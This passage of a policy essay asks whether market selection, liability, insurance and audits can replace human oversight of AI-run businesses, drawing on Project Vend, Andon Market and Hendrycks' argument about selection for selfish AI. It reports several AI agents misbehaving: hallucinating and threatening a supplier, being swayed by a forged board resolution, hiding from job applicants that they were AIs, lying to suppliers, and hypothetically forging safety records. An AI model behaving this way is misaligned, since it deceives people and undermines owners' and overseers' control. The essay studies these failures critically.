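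These figures leave out the injuries to outsiders. When ruins are independent, recklessness raises expected growth by 0.74 percentage points a year. Dividing that by the 2 per cent chance of ruin gives 0.37, so society is worse off if each ruin costs outsiders more than 37 per cent of the courier's capital. Selection favours the reckless whether or not the cost exceeds that threshold. A court could not correct this afterwards, because a ruined company has no assets left to pay damages.

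The shared ruin is an extreme case of correlated failure, in which many organisations fail together because they rely on the same or similar AI models. Ordinary software has already caused milder cases. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and otherwise unrelated airlines, hospitals and banks stopped working on the same day. The incident shows how a fault can spread through a common supplier, but most of the organisations recovered within days, so it doesn't show how such a fault could bankrupt them.

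Using models from several developers may offer less protection than it appears to. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This pattern may not hold for business decisions or for newer models than those tested. If it does, owners who each choose the most accurate model will also reduce the variation that selection needs.

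A large enough shared failure might not remove any firms. Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer argued in *Too Many to Fail* (2007) that a government willing to let one bank close will rescue many that fail together, which gives banks a reason to take the same risks. If couriers with 71 per cent of an industry's capital collapsed in one week, hospitals would still need deliveries. A government might pay to keep the vans running, and the owners who had chosen the popular model would then fare better than one who had failed alone.

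### The firm, the model and the vendor

When an AI-run company closes, the fault may lie in the model that managed it or with the vendor that developed and sold the model. Closure ends only the firm's own combination of instructions, data and spending limits, which is enough if the owner caused the problem, for example by telling the agent to put cost first. If the model caused it, selection works only when other owners recognise this and stop using the model.

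A vendor that supplies a thousand couriers of equal size loses only a thousandth of its income from them when one closes. In the example with independent ruins, the reckless model's customers together grow by 10.7 per cent a year, compared with 10 per cent for the safe model's customers. A vendor whose fees rise with its customers' size will therefore do better by selling the reckless model, at least until lawsuits or bad publicity reach it. The filter that Arbel and colleagues rely on among A-corps has the same limitation.

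Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how much can outlast a company. People ran the company, but its product was an AI service where users talked to chatbots that played characters. It had faced lawsuits from families over the deaths or self-harm of teenage users. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

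The company's costs probably contributed more to its bankruptcy than the harm it caused. In 2025 it spent $10 million a month on computing power, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to court filings reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the filings, legal costs contributed but the business was unsustainable even without them. A harmless service with the same finances would probably have failed too, and a harmful one might have survived if its computing had cost less.

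The service stayed open, and at an auction in December a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform, brand, apps and AI models with a bid of over $32 million, according to Character.ai's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Adult users would keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts of users under 18 would not transfer. The sale covers 21 million accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A court had yet to approve the sale, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

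According to its court notice, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company had asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. In such a sale, people with claims against the old company can generally be paid only from the money the sale raises, and the buyer does not take on most of the old debts. This preserves value for creditors, but it also lets the AI models return to work under an owner who is not liable for what they did before. Some of the technology will remain available to every other company whatever the court decides, because Character.AI had stopped developing its own foundation models to save money and had begun to adapt models whose weights anyone can download.

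Regulators can order a company to destroy a model. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes two such orders by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. In 2022 WW International and its Kurbo programme had to destroy models built with personal information collected from children under 13, and the photo app Everalbum had to destroy models built with biometric data it had collected. State attorneys general cited such cases when they asked the bankruptcy court to exclude sensitive data, and models trained on it, from the Character.AI sale. Both FTC orders concerned unlawfully collected data, not harmful decisions. An equivalent order for AI managers would require every user of a dangerous model to stop using it, and a regulator would first have to identify the model as the cause of the harm.

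### Whether selection favours self-serving AI

So far, selection has acted on companies, and AI models have spread or disappeared as a by-product. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that selection will also shape the AI systems themselves, and for the worse. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three, since they differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers adopt some more than others. Because software generations can be very short, he expects the effects to appear much sooner than in biology.

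Hendrycks calls an agent "selfish" if its behaviour helps it to spread at the expense of others, whatever it intends. An agent that is awkward to switch off will tend to remain in use longer than one that is easy to remove. His main economic argument is that competition pushes owners to loosen the limits they set on their agents. An agent ordered never to break the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught. The second may behave lawfully almost all the time, but it can take a profitable illegal opportunity when one appears. Companies that use it will then outperform the others, which must copy them or lose business. At the delivery company, an agent that would forge a brake record when no inspector was likely to look has an advantage over one that never would.

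The argument assumes that the less constrained agent judges its opportunities correctly. Sakib and colleagues' agents, which turned to offensive memes under pressure, mostly misjudged theirs. A firm constraint can also be worth money if customers can verify it. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks made a series of verbal arguments when he needed a formal model, although biology and economics have many he could have borrowed.

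Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, give the most detailed reply. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by choosing which animals reproduced and often killing those that attacked people. The results of selection depend on who does the selecting. People still decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, so they can select against deceit or power-seeking. AI development also differs from biological evolution in that developers borrow ideas from one another and redesign whole systems with some understanding of the effects. Small selfish changes are therefore less likely to accumulate blindly.

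Hendrycks and others expect a capable agent to hide traits that its developers would reject. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent with a motive to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. Their reply is sound as a point about origins, but it helps an owner less, because a deceptive agent poses the same problem if it acquired its aims in training. Boudry and Friederich set aside a separate argument, that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. Boudry later called the assumptions behind that argument contested in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

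The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Boudry and Friederich warn that a domesticated system may still be dangerous, since people have also bred dogs to fight. They also accept that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves without human control and competed for resources. They call this "going feral", like domestic animals that return to the wild. The self-copying companies that Hoel and Aguirre imagine would come close to this.

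When a company's owner still chooses the agent, the comparison with breeding depends on what the owner can observe. A breeder can see that a dog bites, but an owner who reads only the accounts sees that one agent has lower maintenance costs, and may unknowingly choose an agent that forges records. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for breeding that changes animals in ways nobody planned. Developers can test for forgery before they release a model, but they also want to sell to owners who compare profits.

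The courier example is a simple version of the model that Cowen wanted. The reckless couriers grow faster than the safe ones only while 1.13 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 1.10, where *p* is the yearly chance of closure. This requires *p* to be below about 2.7 per cent. If inspectors found and closed one more reckless courier in every hundred each year, *p* would rise from 2 to 3 per cent, and the reckless group would grow by 9.6 per cent a year, compared with 10 per cent for the safe couriers. A fairly small amount of extra inspection could therefore reverse the direction of selection, provided that the owner of a closed company could not open another the next day with the same AI model.

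## Businesses run by AI so far

The courier companies in these calculations are invented, but AI agents have managed real businesses, including some office vending machines, a gift shop and a café. Their sponsors set them up largely to learn how the agents would fail. These businesses are small, but they help to answer four questions that theory leaves open: who bears the loss when an AI manager makes a bad decision, who notices, what corrects the error, and whether the agent behaves differently afterwards.

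### A simulated chief executive

In an early trial in 2024, Hamza Mudassir, Kamal Munir and colleagues at Cambridge had OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, run a simulated car company. They had 344 people, most of them students and bank executives, play the same game. Each player tried to raise the company's market value for as long as possible before a virtual board dismissed them.

GPT-4o beat the best human players on almost every measure, but the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students. GPT-4o had pushed hard for growth and profit and coped badly with sudden shocks, such as a collapse in demand during a pandemic. The bank executives made much the same mistake.

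Nobody lost any money, and GPT-4o could not learn from being dismissed because dismissal ended the game. The board may also have been punishing bad luck, as real boards do. Still, keeping the job was part of the task, and that did not make GPT-4o cautious enough to avoid dismissal. The result resembles the case of the reckless couriers, who look better every year until the crash.

### Project Vend, first phase

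In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, the start-up behind the vending simulations, put an AI agent in charge of a real shop for about a month. The shop was a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over the office chat system. It could hire Andon Labs staff by the hour to fill the shelves. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius. Claudius was instructed to make a profit and told that the business would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

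The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind, though six cans sell online for $15. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it made up. After someone asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, it bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than they cost. It also gave discount codes to almost anyone who argued for one.

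An Anthropic employee asked why Claudius offered staff a 25 per cent discount when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The sponsors bore the loss. Much of it came from selling goods cheaply to Anthropic's employees, who were best placed to complain but had little reason to.

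Claudius recovered from its strangest error on its own. On 31 March it invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, and when a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained its behaviour as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how Claudius recovered.

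### Project Vend, second phase

The sponsors then changed much of the setup at once. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which covers the second phase, describes newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), software for tracking customers, a web browser, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could collect payment before placing an order but still could not pay suppliers itself, so a person had to confirm each purchase. A strictly AI-run organisation would lack that check. The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

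Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, to put it under more pressure to perform. Seymour set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

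This may have left the shop worse off, because a refund gives up the whole price. Suppose the shop sells items for $20 and in one month grants forty discounts of 25 per cent and five refunds. Those cost it 40 × $5 + 5 × $20 = $300. If discounts fall by 80 per cent and refunds triple, the cost rises to 8 × $5 + 15 × $20 = $340. I made up these figures to illustrate the point, but Anthropic suspects that the business improved in spite of its chief executive, Seymour. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so a second copy of an agent may be a poor substitute for human supervisors.

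Required procedures helped much more. Claudius now had to use its research tools to check the price and delivery time before quoting for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both became realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to an institutional memory. The unwise discounts also became less common, because Claudius had better instructions and customers had grown tired of asking for them.

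People still had to intervene when the agents made mistakes. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign for 400 pounds until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Staff also manipulated a vote on the chief executive's name, and Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to the job, so the project's overseers had to take back control.

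Anthropic later handed Claudius to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. They gave Seymour an official-looking but forged board resolution, apparently written by AI, that suspended its powers and all for-profit sales. Seymour resisted at first, but accepted the decision after discussing it with Claudius, and everything in the machine became free. The business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A board can discipline a manager only if the manager can tell who the board is. Seymour could not, so the forgery gave the reporters as much power over it as its owner had.

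Andon Labs ran similar businesses elsewhere. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it had by then put seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines had more than 500 users and total sales of just over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine.

### Andon Market

Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for the shop and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card, a phone line, security cameras and an instruction to make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna designed the brand, commissioned a mural, set the opening hours and stocked the shelves with books, candles, prints and games. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) called Luna in effect the chief executive.

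Luna claimed in a post under its own name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, that it made dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. It asked "the Board" when it lacked a tool or was unsure about strategy. People also helped with the lease and the permits, according to SFist (2026). Luna was replying to sceptics, one of whom had asked for logs separating its decisions from those of people. An agent's account of its own independence is not a good substitute for such logs.

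Some of Luna's errors were comic. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It chose a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront. On the opening weekend it found it had no staff on the rota, emailed everyone, and got one employee to come in at short notice. Other errors lost it sales. In June two psychiatry researchers from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty wasn't authorised to take payment, so the purchase took about two weeks of emails and faulty payment links, and the mugs arrived broken. Most shoppers would have given up on the first day, and Luna might never have detected the lost sales.

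Luna predicted a profit within three months, but its founders told KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). By August the balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200, according to Ynetnews (*AI agent put in charge of human workers*). Part of the difference paid for setting up the shop and for stock it could still sell, so the true loss was probably smaller. A photograph published on 2 December with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows an unlabelled figure of $26,247.21 on the shop's screen. If that was the balance, the shop had been using up nearly $10,000 a month since August and at that rate would run out of money before the end of February.

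Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. In its first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. The staff put its odder purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and named the shelf the "Hall of Shame" (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

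### The dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's own handbook, written six days before it hired anyone, called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and dismissal if the lateness continued. At this employee's rate, the third late arrival would have come at about the fourth shift. According to TechFeed, Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. On one shift the employee, working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late.

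Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months, but went no further. Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) reports that the handbook had dropped out of Luna's working memory. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna first proposed a formal warning and then recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said that a human boss would have acted much sooner.

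The dismissal is therefore weak evidence that an AI can discipline staff by itself, but better evidence of how rules affect an AI manager. In Project Vend, a written procedure improved decisions because Claudius had to follow it each time a request came in. Luna's handbook was just as clear, but nothing reminded Luna of it when the employee arrived late. Luna could write rules easily, and according to Moneywise it updated the handbook after seeing an employee on camera using a phone during a quiet spell.

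### What corrected the errors

| Error | Who noticed | What corrected it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts and sales below cost (Project Vend) | Customers and Anthropic | New instructions, required checks and visible costs; customers also lost interest | Claudius promised to stop and resumed within days; discounts fell only after the changes |
| Illegal onion contract (Project Vend) | An employee | The employee explained the law | The agents cancelled the deal |
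| Security officer at $10 an hour (Project Vend) | An employee | The employee objected | Claudius said its AI boss would have to approve |
| Wrong chief executive (Project Vend) | The overseers | The overseers took back control | The *Journal*'s reporters later managed a similar trick |
| Eggs without a stove (Stockholm) | Baristas | Baristas explained the problem | Mona proposed another unworkable way to cook them |
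| Nobody on the rota (Andon Market) | Luna | Luna emailed the staff | One employee came in |
| Unenforced lateness rule (Andon Market) | Andon Labs | A reminder to look up the rule | Luna recommended dismissal |

In most of these cases, people noticed and corrected the error. Luna, however, handled two errors itself. It dealt with the empty rota, and after telling NBC why the shop stocked a particular tea, it emailed within minutes to admit that the shop sold no tea. Both errors were easy to check. The discounts and late arrivals did their damage gradually, without one obvious failure, and the agents needed prompting to deal with them. Competition and selection by survival are supposed to punish such slow losses.

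The losses in Project Vend led to improvements only because the owner acted on them. People at Anthropic and Andon Labs looked at the results and rebuilt the system. They had unusually good information, since the customers worked in the same building and complained in writing. An owner who saw only the monthly balance would have known that Claudius was losing money but not about the cubes.

The agents did change their conduct within a conversation. Seymour apologised for the onion contract and cancelled it as soon as it heard about the law. But lasting change usually required a new instruction, tool or model. This fits the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, in which agents responded to consequences described in their instructions, and Vaid's finding that habits fade when one agent hands over to another. The table is limited evidence because it leaves out every error that nobody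 noticed.

It is also impossible to say how much each change contributed. Between the two phases of Project Vend, the sponsors replaced the model, the tools and the instructions, while customers lost interest in tricking the machine. Andon Market presents a similar problem. The Next Web reported that Luna, the employees' manager, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reported Claude Opus 4.8, and by December the shop's screen showed Claude Fable 5.2. Luna's model had therefore changed at least once under the same name.

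### Failures of competence and failures of aim

Some of these failures came from lack of skill. Luna picked a painter on the wrong continent and could not draw its own logo consistently. Better models and tools should reduce such mistakes, and Project Vend's second phase suggests that they do. But when Andon Labs replayed the lateness case with other models, the most advanced reached the same verdict as Luna, while weaker ones hesitated more, according to The Star.

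Other failures came from the agent's goals. Claudius could explain why a discount for 99 per cent of its customers made no sense, but it kept granting one. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful led its agents to run the business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, the agent was pursuing a goal other than profit quite well, and greater skill alone would not fix the problem.

The lateness case involves both. Luna's memory failed when it forgot the handbook, but it still knew about the lateness, having issued warnings and recorded six of the late arrivals. A manager intent on profit would hardly have needed a written rule to act. Petersson blamed the shop's losses on excessive leniency as well as poor business sense.

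Luna's recruitment raises a different concern, because it put the business's interests ahead of other people's. Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that disclosing this in the advertisement would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". That is probably true, but it also means applicants would have wanted to know. A more capable model might only be better at withholding such facts, and some newer models in the vending simulations still lied to suppliers. Petersson worries that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless in pursuing goals, which would make it riskier to let them fire people.

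Most of the errors in these trials hurt the sponsor and did little harm to anyone else. Customers got cheap tungsten, and an employee who came in late kept the job for longer than most bosses would have allowed. This kind of generosity loses money, so agents under ordinary commercial pressure will probably become less generous. The trials offer much less evidence about the delivery company's problem, in which neglecting the brakes saves money and injures a stranger, because a gift shop has few opportunities to save money by endangering other people.

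### Who stood to lose

Andon Labs calls the safety of keeping humans in the loop "a mirage" on its Y Combinator page and aims to build organisations that run without them. Its trials still had a great deal of human protection. Fortune (2026) reports that the company, not Luna, employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay and legal rights. Petersson said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Andon Labs also signed the lease, so the landlord can expect rent from it even if Luna runs out of money. If a separate limited liability company with $100,000 had signed instead, the landlord would have risked losing rent through Luna's bad decisions.

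The sponsors could also afford to lose money. Andon Labs never expected the shop to make a profit, and a shop that loses $40,000 may still be worth keeping open if it brings its owner research findings and newspaper coverage. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. Either way, poor sales will not close Andon Market as they would an ordinary gift shop, so selection by survival has not had a chance to work. The Wall Street Journal's vending machine did go bankrupt, but nobody lost their livelihood and the models that ran it remained in use elsewhere.

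No human ran a comparable shop to measure Luna's against. Many new gift shops lose money in their first months under human owners, so the falling balance is not enough to show how much of the loss was due to Luna.

In September 2026 Andon Labs announced that it was opening its platform to others. Outside users with their own money at stake would have a stronger reason than a research company to notice losses and switch models. As of July 2026, the start-up Skyfall AI was still only planning to buy an existing company and put an AI in charge of it, which would be closer to the case of the delivery company. An established company has suppliers who have given it credit, employees who never applied to work for an AI, and customers who remember how it used to perform. Its accounts from the years when people managed it would also provide the human baseline that Andon Market lacks.

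## Whether these pressures can replace human oversight

In most of the trials, somebody close to the business noticed the agent's mistake, and people at Anthropic or Andon Labs later rebuilt the system. An owner who does without such people relies on financial losses to expose mistakes and prompt corrections. This can work for some decisions and fail badly for others, partly because consequences and inspection affect each other.

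### Substitutes and complements

Two controls are substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable.

Suppose the delivery company's agent misplaces a decimal point and charges $1.20 for a $12 delivery. At 400 deliveries a day, the company loses $4,320 a day. If the owner sees the accounts once a month, the error can cost about $130,000, and having a person check every price list before it took effect could save all of it. If the accounts update every evening, the same check saves only $4,320. Prompt accounts and advance review are substitutes here because both catch the same error.

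Penalties and inspections often work the other way. The company could save $300,000 by falsifying its brake records, a court could take at most the $1 million it had, and inspectors had a 20 per cent chance of catching it. The table shows the expected penalty if inspectors become more thorough, if the company has more to lose, or both.

| Chance of detection | Court can take $1 million | Court can take $1.4 million |
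|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | $200,000 | $280,000 |
| 28 per cent | $280,000 | $392,000 |

Neither change deters the fraud by itself, but the two together do. If the court could take $2 million, a 20 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter the fraud, and more inspection would add no deterrence. Penalties can therefore replace some inspection at a company with plenty to lose, but at a company with few assets, reducing inspection also weakens the penalty's deterrent effect.

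### The argument for doing without inspection

The case for replacing oversight with consequences has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Owners bear the losses that their AI agent's bad decisions cause.
2. Those losses reveal that the agent has bad judgement.
3. Owners can then switch to a better agent.
4. So nobody needs to inspect the agent's decisions.

People already replace many machines that perform badly without knowing how they work. A driver doesn't know how a navigation app picks its routes, but she installs another after a few wrong turns. Relying on owners to discipline organisations run by AI in the same way assumes that everyone can bear the losses until the owner switches, as they can with wrong turns.

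Correcting mistakes after a loss works well for the pricing error. The company loses its own money, the evening accounts show it, and the owner can correct the price or change the agent the next morning. Somebody still has to read the accounts and connect the loss with the price, but nobody has to approve the price in advance.

Suppose the agent turns off the ventilation in a depot where vans idle, which saves $50,000 a year. Ten years later, workers there develop lung disease and claim $5 million. An owner who discounts future money at 8 per cent a year values the ten years of savings at about $336,000 today and the claim at about $2.3 million. If he were sure to pay the claim, he would leave the ventilation on. But by then the company may have closed, run out of money or changed hands. If he puts his chance of paying at 10 per cent, the expected cost of the claim falls to about $232,000,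 which is less than the savings, so he would turn the ventilation off.

The eventual loss will also come too late to help anyone choose a better agent, because the owner will have replaced this one long before the first diagnosis. A buyer might pay less for a company with an unventilated depot, so that the present owner bears the cost at the sale, but the buyer would have to send someone to look at the depot to learn that it was unventilated.

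The argument fails more completely in the case of the forged brake records, because an owner who compares agents by profit will prefer the one that forges. Some owners might even want an agent that forges. Brakel (2026) warns in *Should AIs be people too?* that if AI systems could be legal persons, a firm could set one up to take risks the firm would not take in its own name, and then "simply let it fail".

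A bill summarised by the Missouri House of Representatives aims to prevent this. It would void any attempt to put the blame solely on an AI system, and would not let owners escape liability by labelling a system "aligned". If the system caused significant harm, a court could hold parent companies or key stakeholders directly accountable. Such a law would make owners more likely to bear the losses, but it would not help anyone discover a forged record.

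| Premise | Pricing error, seen within a day | Ventilation off, illness after ten years | Forged brake records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners bear the losses | Yes | Only if the company survives with enough money | No, they gain unless someone finds out |
| Losses reveal bad judgement | Yes, by the evening | Not for ten years | No, the agent looks efficient |
| Owners can switch | Yes | Yes, but too late | Yes, but they have no reason to |

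### Liability as a reason to inspect

Liability can still help with the ventilation and the brakes, because anyone who may have to pay for a failure has a reason to send an inspector beforehand. Owners, lenders and insurers all have money at risk, and lenders and insurers can require an inspection as a condition of a loan or policy.

A bank that lends against the vans will want them insured and in working order. Its loan agreement may also let it demand changes if the company misses a financial target. Greg Nini, David Smith and Amir Sufi found that after American companies broke the terms of their loans, they replaced their chief executives more often and performed better. But a bank with a claim on the vans normally collects before an injured cyclist does, so it has less reason to check whether the vans are a danger to others than whether they exist and hold their value.

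An insurer that covers injuries has interests closer to the cyclist's. In the example of the $20 million crash, an insurer that covers the whole harm and charges only its expected cost will cut the yearly premium from $600,000 to $200,000 if the company adopts the $200,000 brake programme. The programme then pays for itself, even if the company has only $1 million of its own. The insurer has to know that the company is actually carrying out the programme, so it might pay a mechanic $20,000 a year to examine the vans.

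The company would buy this policy only if a legislature made it compulsory. With $1 million to lose and no brake programme, it expects to lose $30,000 a year uninsured, far less than either premium.

### How well insurers monitor

Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that private insurance can make people more careful with dangerous equipment. Michigan once had a public fund that paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks. When the state ended it, tank owners turned to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks, and leaks fell by more than 20 per cent.

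Insurers have been less useful as monitors of boards. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who bought, sold and brokered directors' and officers' insurance in the United States, and found that the insurers did almost nothing to monitor how their customers ran their companies. A board's habits are harder to measure than a tank's age and construction, which are easy to check and very useful for predicting whether it will leak.

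An insurer can test a copy of an AI agent on a thousand simulated maintenance decisions, whereas no human board would agree to such a test. But the developer may update the model a month later, or the owner may instruct the agent to prioritise keeping costs down. A test before the policy begins is therefore worth much less unless the insurer has some right to re-examine the agent later.

By 2026 insurers had begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest exclusion for general liability policies removes cover for bodily injury and property damage, as well as for harms such as defamation. If an agent built on a language model postponed a vehicle's brake service and the vehicle crashed, an insurer using this exclusion could argue that the crash arose from generative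 AI and refuse to pay.

The insurer W. R. Berkley had also drafted what it called an "absolute" exclusion, for directors' and officers' policies and some other professional cover, of claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. An ordinary company could keep much of its cover, but the exclusion would apply to almost everything an AI-run company does. Its directors could lose the insurance that has made it so rare for directors to pay personally.

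Other insurers sold cover specifically for AI. Munich Re had insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system performs worse than it did at the start. In Armilla's example, the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct falls from 95 per cent to 85 per cent. Someone must measure the system's performance before selling the policy and again before paying a claim, so the cover requires inspection. It suits errors better than forgeries, because an agent can forge records without any decline in its performance.

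The hardest part of the risk to insure is many AI agents failing in the same way at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that insurers could pay for a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not for an AI provider's mistake that caused a thousand or ten thousand losses at once. Insurers may therefore stop covering the most widely used agents, where a flaw would do the most damage. If they instead require a person to approve certain decisions, such as postponing a brake service, the owner will pay for human oversight because liability has made it cheaper than operating uninsured.

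### What outside auditors check

An outside auditor can look for harm before anyone has made a claim. In 2026 American governments focused on auditing the companies that develop the most advanced models. On 29 September the leaders of several such companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House. Görgen (2026) objected in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitments left audits to the companies' own boards and named no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An Illinois law signed in July, SB 315, goes further by requiring large developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

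Neither measure requires anyone to audit the delivery company, which only uses a model, but the company could still benefit from an audit of the model. An auditor who found that a popular model forges records would protect every courier that relied on it, including those whose accounts looked excellent. No courier could learn this from its own losses until it was too late. But the auditor would not see the instructions each owner gives the agent, and a sound model can do harm if its owner tells it to put cost before everything else.

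It also matters who chooses the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Many auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Under the White House commitments, companies hire their own auditors, as factories in Gujarat normally did.

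An auditor can find repeated problems without reading every decision. If the delivery agent has wrongly postponed 5 per cent of brake services, a random sample of 60 services has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. Sampling is less reliable for finding isolated acts, and a sample of that size would almost certainly miss a single forged record among ten thousand.

The delivery company's auditor also does not have to know more about fleet management than the agent. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares the problem with the one American courts face when they review expert government agencies. Even if a judge cannot tell whether an agency set the right safety limit, she can check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than plausible ones invented afterwards. The auditor could likewise compare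 the agent's recorded reason for each postponed service with the van's mileage.

Caputo suggests that tools for reading an AI model's reasoning could make such checks more reliable than they are with human officials, but the experiments in which training taught models to conceal their intentions count against this. A record of what an agent did, such as a vehicle's mileage, is better evidence than the agent's explanation, provided the agent does not also control the record.

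### Whether markets punish poorly controlled AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give markets a larger role. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but could still be controlled by ordinary means. They expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth using, so companies will have a commercial incentive to control it. They also think regulation should strengthen that incentive, so their argument does not imply that markets are enough.

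Self-driving cars offer some evidence that market pressure can discipline companies, because Waymo, which expanded cautiously, outlasted several less careful rivals. One was Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding part of the video. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The market did punish poor control, but only after an official had seen the footage and the permits had been suspended.

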